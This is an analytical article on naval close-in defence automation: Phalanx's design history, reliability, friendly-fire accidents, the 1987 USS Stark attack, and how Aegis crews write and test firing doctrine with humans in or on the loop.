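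As in the earlier raid, gaps between the missiles help the defence. The gun needs about 4.6 seconds from opening fire on one slow missile to being ready for the next. If the missiles arrive at least that far apart, the gun can engage each one from its full range, and the magazine would last for six missiles at roughly 235 rounds each. A second mount also helps, although each mount can turn only about 150 degrees to either side, which leaves a blind arc behind it.

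Chuck Hill's CG Blog (2024), a site on Coast Guard affairs, objects to Phalanx partly on these grounds. It says an enemy would probably fire several missiles at a ship, and that other countries have had plenty of time to build missiles that can beat Phalanx because its basic design dates from 1973. The argument from age is weaker than the argument from numbers, because the Navy has since replaced most of the gun's important parts, but each mount still has only one gun. The blog also acknowledges the weapon's main attraction, which is that its ammunition costs very little compared with defensive missiles.

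Hitting the missile may not save the ship from damage. An object falling from 5 metres takes about one second to reach the water. Without air resistance, wreckage from the slow missile would travel 300 metres in that second, and wreckage from the fast one 850. Light fragments slow down quickly, but an engine or an unexploded warhead keeps much of its speed. In the example, heavy pieces of the fast missile could easily reach the ship from 380 metres. Wreckage can also bounce off the sea, as the remains of a target drone did in 1983 before striking the frigate USS Antrim.

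### What the crew can set and override

Sailors control Phalanx from a panel near the mount or from another in the combat information centre, the room where the crew directs combat. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a page from a US Navy training manual, describes two main modes. In automatic mode, a human stays on the loop and can use an override to break off an engagement. In manual mode, the computer does everything up to the decision to shoot, then displays a "recommend fire" signal and waits for the operator, who is in the loop, to fire.

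The crew can also adjust the minimum and maximum speeds within the system's limits. Raising the minimum excludes more slow aircraft but may also exclude a slow missile. On ships where a larger combat system controls the gun, that system can set its mode and firing rules, according to FAS. The Ship Self-Defense System, which the Navy developed for ships without Aegis, combines IFF replies with data from several radars before it recommends or fires a weapon. This lets the ship take IFF into account even though the gun itself does not.

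If the threat ranking appears at 9,100 metres and the gun opens fire at the distances in the example, an operator supervising automatic mode has about 24 seconds to stop it from firing at a missile travelling at 300 metres per second, and about 7 seconds for one at 850. A friendly jet at 250 metres per second would allow slightly longer than the slower missile. That is enough time to press a button, and perhaps to check one doubtful track if the operator is already watching it.

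Manual mode delays firing at a worse moment. In the simple choice test described earlier, people took about 0.55 seconds to press the right button. The slow missile covers 165 metres in that time and the fast one 470. A sailor who waits for "recommend fire" before considering what the target might be will probably be too late, so in practice the operator has to make that judgement while the gun is still tracking. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy boosts ship defenses with multi-year Phalanx CIWS upgrade plan* says crews need an automatic system "backed by rapid human validation". Such validation seems realistic for a slow missile that the crew is expecting, but doubtful for a fast one.

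Neither mode protects a ship whose gun is on standby, as the crew of the frigate USS Stark found in 1987.

### From the first trials to Block 1B

A trial on USS King in 1973 showed that the prototype needed more work. In 1975 the Navy put another on the disused destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham and fired several kinds of missile at the ship. NavWeaps reports that the gun destroyed all of them before they reached it, including a Walleye, a television-guided glide bomb. The test was realistic in one important respect, since the weapons were flying at a ship, but NavWeaps does not say whether any of them approached at the same time.

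The 1977 trial on USS Bigelow included heavy radar jamming and small targets flying near islands. Phalanx picked out the targets and exceeded its requirements for reliability and maintenance. Operating near land was still harder than its designers had assumed. Rzemien and Roulette of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory recorded raw signals from pre-production versions of the next search radar on a target ship off southern California. An island 3.6 kilometres away returned echoes strong enough to overload the receiver, which weakens the small signals from real targets. Later studies confirmed that the standard model had underestimated land echoes by at least a factor of ten. The manufacturer used the laboratory's analysis to choose the final circuit design and set the receiver's sensitivity.

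The Navy has changed the gun considerably since it entered service. Apte (2004), in *Optimizing Phalanx Weapon System Life-Cycle Support*, a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, dates the main versions as follows. (The table omits a minor one from 1992.)

| Version | Year | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 1980 | Original version: 3,000 rounds a minute, 989 in the magazine |
| Block 1 | 1988 | Radar search up to the vertical, faster targets, 1,550-round magazine |
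| Block 1, baseline 1 | 1991 | Air-driven gun firing 4,500 rounds a minute, more sensitive search radar |
| Block 1A | 1996 | New computer for manoeuvring targets, basic link to the ship's self-defence system |
| Block 1B | 1999 | Infrared camera, longer and thicker barrels, heavier bullets |

Most of these changes were made to counter missiles that fly faster, dive or weave. The higher firing rate mattered because the gun has so little time to fire. At 3,000 rounds a minute, it can fire fewer than 90 rounds in the 1.75 seconds available against the fast missile, and the early guns took up to half a second to reach full speed. Reloading also became faster. Two men needed 10 to 30 minutes to reload Block 0, while Block 1 takes less than five minutes. A missile at 300 metres per second can fly 90 kilometres in five minutes, so a crew that empties the magazine during a raid still has little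 chance of refilling it before the raid ends.

Block 1B added small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft to the gun's targets. The original tests are poorly suited to these, because a fishing boat and an attacking speedboat may move in much the same way. Block 1B has an infrared camera that forms an image from heat, by day or night, and an operator uses the image to identify the target. According to a 2004 U.S. Navy fact sheet, Phalanx engages missiles and aircraft automatically, while Block 1B has a "man-in-the-loop" system for boats, helicopters, small aircraft and floating mines.

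The Navy could involve a person here because these targets are slow. A boat travelling at 20 metres per second, about 39 knots, needs 75 seconds to cover the 1,490 metres that a subsonic missile covers in five. The camera also improved the system's automatic operation, because it helps the radar track some missiles.

Around 1988 the Navy replaced the gun's depleted uranium rounds with tungsten ones, to reduce sailors' exposure to radiation and the ammunition's effect on the environment. The later round for Block 1B has a penetrator about 50 percent heavier, according to the gun maker's data sheet, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)*. The extra weight increased the round's effective range but made jams more likely. According to NavWeaps, the round's different centre of gravity put it slightly out of position as it left the gun, and the feed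 mechanism dented the case.

### Keeping the guns working

Phalanx can fire without a human operator, but it still needs people to maintain it, and in the late 1990s the Navy struggled to do so. *Defense Acquisitions* (2000), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, took the Navy's figures for how often its defensive equipment was working and compared them with the fleet's standard of 80 percent.

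| Version | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 71% | 82% | 68% |
| Block 1, baseline 0 | 80% | 78% | 81% |
| Block 1, baselines 1 and 2, and Block 1A | 72% | 77% | 73% |

Only three of the nine figures reached the standard. GAO's data cover only versions earlier than Block 1B, which did not become operational on a ship until September 2000, although NavWeaps attributes the low rates of this period to Block 1B. The causes GAO lists include overhauls delayed by lack of money, hydraulic faults, missing spare parts, inexperienced crews and too few people to do the maintenance.

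If each Phalanx works 73 percent of the time, a frigate with one would have no working gun 27 percent of the time. A destroyer with two would have no working gun 7 percent of the time and both working just over half the time, if the guns failed independently. But guns on the same ship share a crew and a store of parts, so their failures are probably linked, which would make the chance of losing both higher than 7 percent. GAO also found that the Navy's assessments of ships' self-defence assumed that the equipment never broke down, the weather was perfect and the crew made no mistakes.

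Apte's study helps explain why the problem lasted. By 2004 the Navy had 308 mounts on 158 ships in six different versions, each needing its own spare parts and expertise. Expensive repairs led to budget cuts, which reduced preventive maintenance, so more guns broke down and needed expensive repairs. From 1999 the Navy used a cheaper type of overhaul that left parts in place if they looked sound, even when they were near the end of their working life. Some of these parts failed soon after the gun returned to service.

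More reliable parts were not enough to fix this. Apte uses the standard formula:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time + waiting time for parts and help)

Between 2001 and 2002, the average time between failures in the air-defence role rose from 561 to 649 hours, but availability fell from 75 to 65 percent as the average wait for parts and help grew from 136 to 220 hours. In 2003 the wait fell to 142 hours, the time between failures rose to 795, and availability recovered to 81 percent. Crews asked for outside technical help about three times as often in 2003 as in 1997. Although the gun could run an engagement by itself for a few seconds, it depended on technicians and parts that were often ashore to keep it ready.

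### The Navy's plans in 2026

The US Navy intends to keep Phalanx for some years. In September 2025, Army Recognition described the Navy's plans for new production, upgrades and overhauls through 2029. SlashGear's *The US Navy Is Upgrading Its Destroyer Deck Guns* reported in October 2026 that contracts will keep the programme running until at least 2029. The current version, Block 1B Baseline 2, has a more sensitive digital search radar. A Phalanx of this generation on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile in January 2024.

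The remaining modifications are mostly meant to improve reliability. HigherGov's *CIWS Mods*, a page on the relevant budget line, describes an electric drive to replace the air-driven one and redesigned parts to reduce ammunition jams. The Navy requested $8.1 million for this line for 2026, compared with $107 million in 2015. Much of the drop is probably due to the completion of the large radar upgrade. The line does not cover overhauls.

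Other weapons are taking over parts of Phalanx's job. *Navy Destroyer Packs New 'Piggy-Backed' Point Defense System* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the Mk 38 Mod 4, a mount that combines a 30-millimetre cannon with a heavy machine gun and is especially useful against drones. At least one destroyer, USS Mustin, now has it, and SlashGear reports that the Navy ordered 22 more on 7 October 2026 under a three-year contract worth $197 million. Sailors operate the mount remotely through cameras and other sensors.

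Against missiles, the Navy seems to favour weapons with a longer reach. El Cronista's *Navy plans to add next-generation destroyer (DDG(X)) with 96 standard VLS cells* reports that the design for its next destroyer includes two launchers for the Rolling Airframe Missile, with 21 missiles each. These missiles home in on their targets after launch, so a launcher can fire at a second attacker before the outcome of the first shot is known. The Navy plans to buy the first of these destroyers in the early 2030s.

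## Phalanx in service: wrong targets, and the USS Stark with its gun on standby

Guns like Phalanx have both fired at the wrong thing and failed to fire at a real missile. Four accidents between 1983 and 1996 killed two people, destroyed an aircraft and damaged three ships. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles while the ship's Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died.

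### Four accidents

| Ship and year | What the gun fired at | What people had ordered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Antrim, 1983 | A target drone flying at the ship | Live firing in an exercise | Wreckage hit the Antrim and killed a civilian instructor |
| USS El Paso, 1989 | A drone it had already hit, as it fell | Live firing in an exercise | Bullets hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer |
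| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Decoy chaff from the battleship USS Missouri | Automatic target acquisition during an Iraqi attack | Four bullets hit the Missouri but injured nobody |
| Yūgiri (Japan), 1996 | An American A-6E aircraft towing a target | Firing at the towed target, too early | The aircraft crashed after its crew of two ejected |

The Antrim's gun worked as intended and destroyed the drone at close range. But the drone had been flying straight at the ship, so the pieces kept going, bounced off the sea and hit the ship, where leftover fuel started a fire. Better target tests or a quicker operator would not have prevented this. The organisers could have sent the drone past one side of the ship, but that would have made the exercise less realistic.

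On the El Paso, the target tests were at fault. The gun had hit its drone, but the falling drone still counted as a threat, so the gun fired again. The second burst was fatal because the gun had to aim lower as the drone fell, and the Iwo Jima was in the line of fire. The tests do not check what lies behind a target.

The Jarrett accident happened in combat during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards a group of allied ships, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester stopped the attack with its own missiles. During the attack, the Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metal strips used as decoys, and the Jarrett's Phalanx locked on to it. Chaff drifts with the wind, so it should have been too slow to pass the gun's speed test, and public accounts do not explain why it passed. The gun may have picked up a cartridge just after launch,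 when it was still moving fast.

The Missouri was 3.7 to 5.6 kilometres from the Jarrett, far beyond the gun's effective range. But bullets that miss can fly about 5.5 kilometres, so the gun endangers ships beyond that range. A crew can block the gun from firing towards a friendly ship, but the blocked direction changes whenever either ship moves, and a missile may come from that direction.

A premature order to fire caused the Yūgiri accident, although Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault. They said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the aircraft, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reported that Japan's naval chief later ruled out mechanical failure. That October, The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*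 (1996) reported the official inquiry's findings that the gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before contacting the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake.

The officer had to wait until the aircraft was out of danger and then fire before the target had passed. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* puts the aircraft at 700 feet and 340 knots, or 175 metres per second. Accounts of the tow cable's length differ widely. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. A user-written entry, Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), gives 5.5 to 6 kilometres. The 100-metre figure is hard to believe because it would put a manned aircraft very close to a live-fire target.

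If the aircraft flew straight over the ship with the target 4 kilometres behind, the target would have entered the gun's effective range about 6 seconds after the aircraft flew out of it. With 6 kilometres of cable, the gap would have been about 17 seconds. As it approached, the aircraft could pass all of the gun's tests, and it probably returned a much stronger echo than a target two metres long. The exercise was also meant to test the crew's response time, which gave the officer a reason to hurry.

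### The Stark: what the crew knew

In the spring of 1987, Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. By the end of that year Iraq had made 283 such attacks and Iran 168, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *No Higher Honor*. The United States was neutral but treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. On the evening of 17 May, an Iraqi Mirage F1 fighter fired two French-made Exocet sea-skimming missiles at the Stark in international waters. Iraq said the attack was a mistake.

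Two American inquiries followed. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation and reported on 12 June. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released his findings with most of the opinions blacked out. Congressional staff spent about three days in Bahrain preparing the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987). They interviewed only enlisted sailors, and the officers under investigation followed legal advice not to give them statements. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* compares the two inquiries and describes Sharp's as more authoritative because he cross-examined everyone involved.

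The Stark had received several general warnings. In February, staff officers told the crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. A message of 14 May predicted that Iraqi attack flights in the central Gulf would continue. On 16 May another message warned that an indiscriminate attack was possible, and the captain, Glenn Brindel, attended an intelligence briefing on the recent flights. Iraq flew two more of these flights the next morning. The rules of engagement included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

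But the flights had also become routine. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 in the previous nine months. They hit 40 ships, none of them American warships.

An American radar aircraft had followed the Mirage since about 20:00, and the destroyer USS Coontz passed the Mirage's position to the Stark every few minutes. At about 20:15 Brindel told the tactical action officer to watch the Mirage closely. The times below for the last minutes are approximate because Sharp's team had to reconcile several records.

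| Local time | Distance of the Mirage (nautical miles) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 21:02 | – | The tactical action officer learns that the Mirage will pass within 4 miles. Its radar locks on to the ship for several seconds. |
| 21:03 | 43 | A radar operator asks to send the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer tells him to wait. |
| 21:05 | 32.5 | The Mirage turns towards the ship. Nobody in the control room notices. |
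| 21:07 | 22.5 | The Mirage fires its first missile. A lookout sees a bright light but reports it as a surface contact. The tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for the captain. |
| 21:08 | 12 | The crew sends two radio warnings. The Mirage fires its second missile. |
| 21:09 | 10 | The crew locks a fire-control radar on to the Mirage. A lookout reports a missile, but the report does not reach the tactical action officer. The first missile hits. |

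The second missile hit 20 to 30 seconds after the first. At 300 metres per second, a missile needs about 2 minutes and 20 seconds to cover 22.5 nautical miles. If the crew had understood what the lookout saw, it would therefore have had more time to react than a ship that first detects a missile at the horizon.

### The Stark: the state of its defences

The Stark carried several layers of defence and used none of them.

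- **Search radar.** It was working, but the equipment that should have detected and tracked targets automatically was broken. An operator followed the Mirage by hand.
- **Warning receiver.** This listens for enemy radars. Its operator had switched off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. Neither operator saw a missile warning on the screen.
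- **Missiles and 76-millimetre gun.** Both were available, but nobody ordered their use. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the missiles could have engaged the aircraft but not the Exocets.
- **Chaff.** A sailor had to go on deck to arm the launchers, which took about 45 seconds. The ship never fired them.
- **Phalanx.** The gun was on standby, and its operator had left for the toilet at about 20:50. He had told the senior technician but not the tactical action officer.

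The weapons control officer's position was also unmanned. When an officer finally went to take it, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair and had to get up. Brindel, the captain, believed the ship was meant to be at readiness condition "yellow", while the tactical action officer thought it was the lower "white".

Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He said sailors were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit (*No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Los Angeles Times).

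Sharp's inquiry found that the gun stayed on standby throughout and that nobody had even switched it to manual mode. The U.S. Naval Institute gives a third version, in which the crew put the gun on standby only at about 21:08. Sharp's finding deserves the most weight because he examined both the witnesses and the ship's equipment. Brindel also told the reporters that he was in the command centre during the attack, but Sharp found that he was in his cabin until the first missile hit.

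In manual mode, the gun cannot fire without a person's approval. Brindel's concern about friendly aircraft is therefore a good reason to avoid automatic mode, but it does not explain why the gun was on standby instead of in manual. The findings suggest it was on standby simply because the watch did not expect an attack and had nobody at the console.

A few weeks of neglect may have made matters worse. A badly connected wire had made the gun intermittently fail one of its tests. Brindel did not report the fault, because the crew had ordered a part and his combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in "battle short", an emergency setting that overrides safety cut-outs. The crew had not test-fired the gun since 22 March, although the maintenance schedule required more frequent firings. Some sailors wrongly believed that they could test-fire it only in an approved gunnery area.

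In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, unnamed officials said that Phalanx should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. They found its silence troubling, but stressed that they knew of no evidence that the gun could not have fired. If the gun was on standby, it may not have been searching at all, which would explain the silence without a malfunction. The U.S. Naval Institute, however, says that the gun does search on standby.

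### Could the gun have stopped the missiles?

In the earlier example of two slow missiles, Phalanx needed about 4.6 seconds from opening fire on one to being ready for the next. The Exocets arrived 20 to 30 seconds apart, so in automatic mode the gun could have engaged each from its full range.

The direction of the attack was much less favourable for the Stark's Phalanx, which stood on the hangar roof near the stern, facing backwards. If the gun could turn the usual 150 degrees to either side, it covered everything except a 60-degree wedge over the bow. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, right at the edge of that wedge. Turning the ship 30 degrees to the right, which takes a frigate well under a minute, would have brought them well within the gun's arc. But the Stark held its course from when it detected the Mirage until the second missile hit.

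Sharp concluded that the ship could have defended itself if the crew had used its equipment properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. That is plausible as a judgement of what the equipment could do, but nobody can say whether this gun would have hit both missiles. Stopping either one would have helped. Each Exocet brought about 300 pounds (136 kilograms) of propellant into the ship, and the Navy found that the first, which did not explode, did more damage than the second because it carried burning propellant deeper inside.

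The Stark's crew could also have saved time without firing at anyone or putting a friendly aircraft at risk. Three days earlier, when an approaching Mirage was 39 miles from the Coontz, that ship's crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship side-on so that its weapons could fire, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned towards the ship, so the crew did not have to decide whether to fire.

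### What the Navy did afterwards

The Navy put most of the blame on people. Sharp wrote that Brindel "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the control-room team's readiness for air attack had disintegrated. A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy instead reprimanded both men and they left the service.

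Sharp reported less than a month after the attack, and by then the Navy had changed its rules of engagement in the Gulf. A separate panel under James Goodrich, a former Navy undersecretary, recommended better firefighting and damage-control equipment for future ships. The attack also left officers in the Gulf more afraid of waiting too long, which is relevant to USS Vincennes's shootdown of an airliner the following year.

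### The Sheffield and the Hanit

An Exocet had already caught a British crew unprepared during the Falklands War. On 4 May 1982, Argentine Super Étendard jets hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield with one, killing 20 people, and the ship sank six days later. The Sheffield had no close-in gun, so it relied mainly on warning and chaff against sea-skimming missiles. Its satellite link interfered with the receiver that should have detected the jets' radar. Another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, did detect the radar and sent a warning, but earlier false alarms had made officers in the fleet sceptical. The Royal Navy's board of inquiry found that the Sheffield's air-warfare officer was out of the operations room when the warning came, and that the crew neither fired chaff nor called the captain. The Sheffield's defence therefore failed in much the same way as the Stark's, although Britain was at war.

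The Israeli corvette Hanit did have such a gun, as well as Barak missiles designed to shoot down anti-ship missiles. On 14 July 2006 it was blockading Lebanon when Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, hit it with a missile fired from the shore and killed four sailors. The ship's automatic defences were not active. According to later reports, this was because Israeli officers did not believe that Hezbollah had such a missile, and because Israeli aircraft flying nearby might have come under fire by mistake. The second reason is the one Brindel gave for avoiding automatic mode in 1987.

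The U.S. Naval Institute attributes much of the Stark's failure to a peacetime frame of mind. The attacks on the Sheffield and the Hanit suggest this is only part of the explanation. All three crews were in dangerous waters, but each had reasons not to expect the attack that hit its ship.

### Choosing the setting before the attack

The crews of the Jarrett and the Stark both had to decide how much to let their Phalanx guns do automatically. The Jarrett's crew let the gun choose targets during a real attack, and it hit a friendly ship. The Stark's crew left the gun inactive, which removed the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft but also meant it could not hit an Exocet.

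No setting removes both dangers, because a missile and a harmless object can look alike on radar for the first few seconds. Suppose a single radar check classes a harmless object as a threat one time in ten, and a real missile nine times in ten. If the gun requires two positive checks in a row and the checks are independent, it accepts only one harmless object in a hundred as a target, but it also rejects 19 percent of missiles at the first attempt instead of 10 percent. The second check also takes time, during which the missile comes closer. A looser test lets the gun fire sooner and reject fewer missiles, but it accepts more harmless objects as targets.

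The choice between automatic and a slower mode can be written in the same terms. Counting only lives, automatic mode is better if:

p × L > q × F

- p is the chance that a missile attacks during the watch and that only automatic mode would stop it.
- L is the number of people a hit would kill.
- q is the chance that automatic mode fires at a friendly aircraft during the watch.
- F is the number of people on that aircraft.

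If the missile would kill 37 people, as on the Stark, and a mistaken shot would kill the two crew of a jet, automatic mode is better unless the mistaken shot is more than 18.5 times as likely as the missile. If the mistaken shot would instead hit an airliner carrying 200 people, automatic mode is better only if the missile is at least 5.4 times as likely as the mistake. But an airliner seldom flies low and fast towards a ship, so the chance of shooting one down by mistake should be very small if the gun's tests work. The formula also leaves out the political damage from shooting down a friendly country's aircraft, which was a serious concern for American officers in the Gulf.

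The crew has to estimate p and q in advance, and experience can mislead it. The Stark's crew could point to 330 Iraqi flights without an attack on an American warship. If every flight carried the same risk, one can infer from that record, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk was below about 0.9 percent per flight. At 37 flights a month, a 0.9 percent risk would mean about one attack every three months.

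False alarms also change how people behave. The sailor at the Stark's warning receiver thought its alarm was too sensitive and could not make it more selective, so he turned the sound off. That removed a warning that might have reached him while he was busy with something else. An alarm or automatic mode that makes too many mistakes can therefore protect a ship less than a more selective one, because people stop using it.

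A crew can change the setting during a voyage, however. The danger of automatic mode depends on which friendly aircraft are low and close at the time. Before the first missile hit, the Mirage never came closer than about 10 nautical miles, which is far outside the gun's range, so Phalanx in automatic mode would not have fired at it. The Stark's crew could have kept the gun in manual mode while the Mirage flew past and switched to automatic when it turned towards the ship, about four minutes before the first hit. Somebody would have had to notice the turn and have an operator at the console.

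## Aegis: firing rules that the crew sets in advance

The Stark's crew had one automatic gun, which they could set to standby, manual or automatic. The crew of an Aegis ship can choose a different degree of automation for each kind of target. They might let the computer fire by itself at sea-skimming missiles but require an officer's approval for every shot at an aircraft. Aegis also has a much longer range than Phalanx, which can hit a target about 1.5 kilometres away. Aegis can track high-flying aircraft at several hundred kilometres and fire missiles at them from more than 100, so a wrong decision can kill people far from the ship.

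### From the radar to the launcher

Aegis finds its targets mainly with the SPY radar, whose flat panels sit on the ship's superstructure. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can search for targets, track them and help guide missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets.

The radar's data go to the command and decision computers, which the Navy calls the core of the system. They compare each track with the rules that the crew has activated. If a track meets the rules for firing, the weapon control computers work out which missile to use, when to launch it and where it should meet the target.

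Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, described several trade-offs in that choice in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* (2021). The ship can fire a long-range missile early, wait and fire a different one, or attack the aircraft or ship that is about to launch a missile. Waiting may save a scarce missile, but it leaves less time for a second shot.

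The missiles stand in vertical cells in the deck. The earliest Aegis cruisers lacked these cells, which arrived with USS Bunker Hill. The cells let a ship carry a wider choice of weapons, including Tomahawk missiles for attacking targets on land and rockets for attacking submarines.

*Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) explains that after the Second World War, crews coordinated separate sensors and weapons by hand. Radar-guided missiles made that impossible, because only a computer could do the continuous calculations that keep radar and missile working together. Before putting Aegis on a ship, the Navy assembled nearly all of it at a test site on land, simulating only the missiles and launchers. On most other ships of the time, the major parts first worked together after installation.

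### Guiding several missiles at once

Many of the ship's missiles need a separate radar, called an illuminator, to find the target. The illuminator points a narrow beam at the target, and the missile homes in on the reflection. An Arleigh Burke destroyer has three illuminators and a Ticonderoga cruiser has four.

An Aegis missile flies most of the way on instructions from the ship and needs an illuminator only at the end. The illuminator therefore does not have to stay on one target for the whole engagement, unlike the radar directors on older ships.

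In the invented raid from earlier, each engagement occupied one of three guidance channels for 16 seconds. Suppose instead that a missile needs an illuminator only for the last 6 of those seconds, so the ship can launch three more missiles while the first three are still in flight. Against the slow attackers, a ship that fires automatically then has time for 33 engagements instead of 15. Against the fast ones, it still completes only three, because the second group of missiles would arrive 22 seconds after the tracks form and the attackers hit the ship after 20.

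Two newer missiles, the SM-6 and the Evolved Sea Sparrow Block 2, avoid this limit because they carry their own radar transmitters. If the ship in the example could fire such missiles at all ten fast attackers at once, an average of three would get through instead of 7.9. Calabrese cautioned that how far a ship can rely on these missiles depends on the mission.

### What a doctrine statement contains

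Aegis crews control the automation with doctrine statements. Each is a rule of the form "if a track meets these conditions, do this". Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper that she wrote at the Naval War College as a US Navy commander, lists the conditions that a rule can use:

- **Position:** the track's distance, direction and altitude, or an area on the map.
- **Movement:** its course and speed, whether it is approaching, and how close to the ship it will pass.
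- **Identity:** the label that the crew or the computer has given it.
- **IFF:** the track's reply, if there was one.
- **Category:** whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

The last three give Aegis an advantage over Phalanx, which tests only how an object moves. An Aegis rule can exclude an aircraft because someone has identified it as friendly.

Doctrine statements can also focus the radar on the sectors where the crew expects an attack. A weapons rule can have the computer either prepare a shot for a person to approve or carry out the whole engagement.

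The most detailed public account of how crews write these rules is in *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018). Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Pentagon official, visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the planned missions and the intelligence on the region and likely enemies, then recommends a set of rules to the captain. A destroyer going to the Persian Gulf might need different rules from one going to the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ. Montgomery says the crew should also revise the rules whenever the ship moves to a new area.

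When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules on the local traffic. They leave the radar and the rules on but disable the weapons, and check whether the computer would fire at anything harmless. If a rule marks a regular ferry flight as a target, for example, they can rewrite the rule.

Crews group the rules into two kinds of package. One is for when they have time to examine each possible threat. The other is for saturation attacks, and the captain can activate all of its rules with one button. Only the captain, or an officer to whom the captain has delegated the authority in writing, may activate weapons rules. Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months with no rule active, as long as the rules were tested and ready.

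### One rule and three tracks

The following rule is invented, and far simpler than a real one would be:

*If an air track is within 30 kilometres, below 100 metres, approaching at more than 200 metres per second and going to pass within 2 kilometres of the ship, and if it has neither a friendly label nor a friendly IFF reply, fire at it automatically.*

Suppose that three tracks come within 30 kilometres. The friendly jet's transponder is broken.

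| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 metres | Yes (10 m) | No (10,000 m) | Yes (60 m) |
| Faster than 200 metres per second | Yes (280 m/s) | Yes (240 m/s) | Yes (250 m/s) |
| Will pass within 2 kilometres | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No friendly label or IFF reply | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody has labelled it |
| Result | Aegis fires | Aegis does not fire | Aegis fires unless somebody has labelled it friendly |

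The airliner meets every condition except altitude, and failing that one is enough to protect it, even if a nervous operator has labelled it hostile. Scharre similarly argues that Aegis, operating under well-written doctrine, should not have fired on Iran Air 655, the airliner that the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 on its captain's order.

The altitude condition also leaves a gap, because some anti-ship missiles approach from high up and dive. The crew could add a second rule for anything approaching at more than 600 metres per second at any height, since no airliner flies that fast. This is better than deleting the altitude condition, which would make the first rule cover the airliner too. Even with both rules, a missile that flies at 280 metres per second and climbs to 300 metres before diving would meet neither at the top of its climb.

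The safety of a friendly jet with a broken transponder depends on its label in the ship's computer. If the ship has followed the jet since take-off, somebody has probably labelled it friendly, and the broken transponder does not matter. But if the jet drops below the radar horizon and reappears, the computer may start a new track with no label.

The rule's distance limit helps in that case. With the radar antenna 20 metres above the water, the jet at 60 metres comes over the horizon about 50 kilometres away and takes about 80 seconds to reach the 30-kilometre limit. The crew can use that time to identify it by calling it on the radio or asking the carrier. The missile at 10 metres appears only 31.5 kilometres away and reaches the limit in about 5 seconds. The ship in the invented raid needed 12 seconds to form its tracks, so the limit would hardly delay firing at the missile.

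### From manual to Auto-Special

Aegis has four settings for firing. At Dahlgren, Galluch had a team of trained sailors demonstrate them for Scharre on a simulator.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do | Time to fire in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Choose the target, prepare the shot and fire | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Decide and fire | Less than half the manual time |
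| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Take a deliberate action before it fires | Not given |
| Auto-Special | Carries out the whole engagement | Nothing, but a person can stop it | A few seconds |

A human is in the loop in the first three settings and on the loop only in Auto-Special. The crew can combine the settings, for example by using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles.

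These times mostly reflect how fast a crew can carry out a decision rather than make one, because the sailors knew that a single simulated target was coming and their captain told them to shoot at it. Even under these conditions, the manual time would probably be too long against the faster of the two missiles discussed earlier, which leaves the ship 32 seconds, but not against the slower one.

Galluch's own reason for automation was the crew's workload. He thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. But a watch of ten or twelve people might also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats when cruise missiles arrived from several directions, and they could easily miss one.

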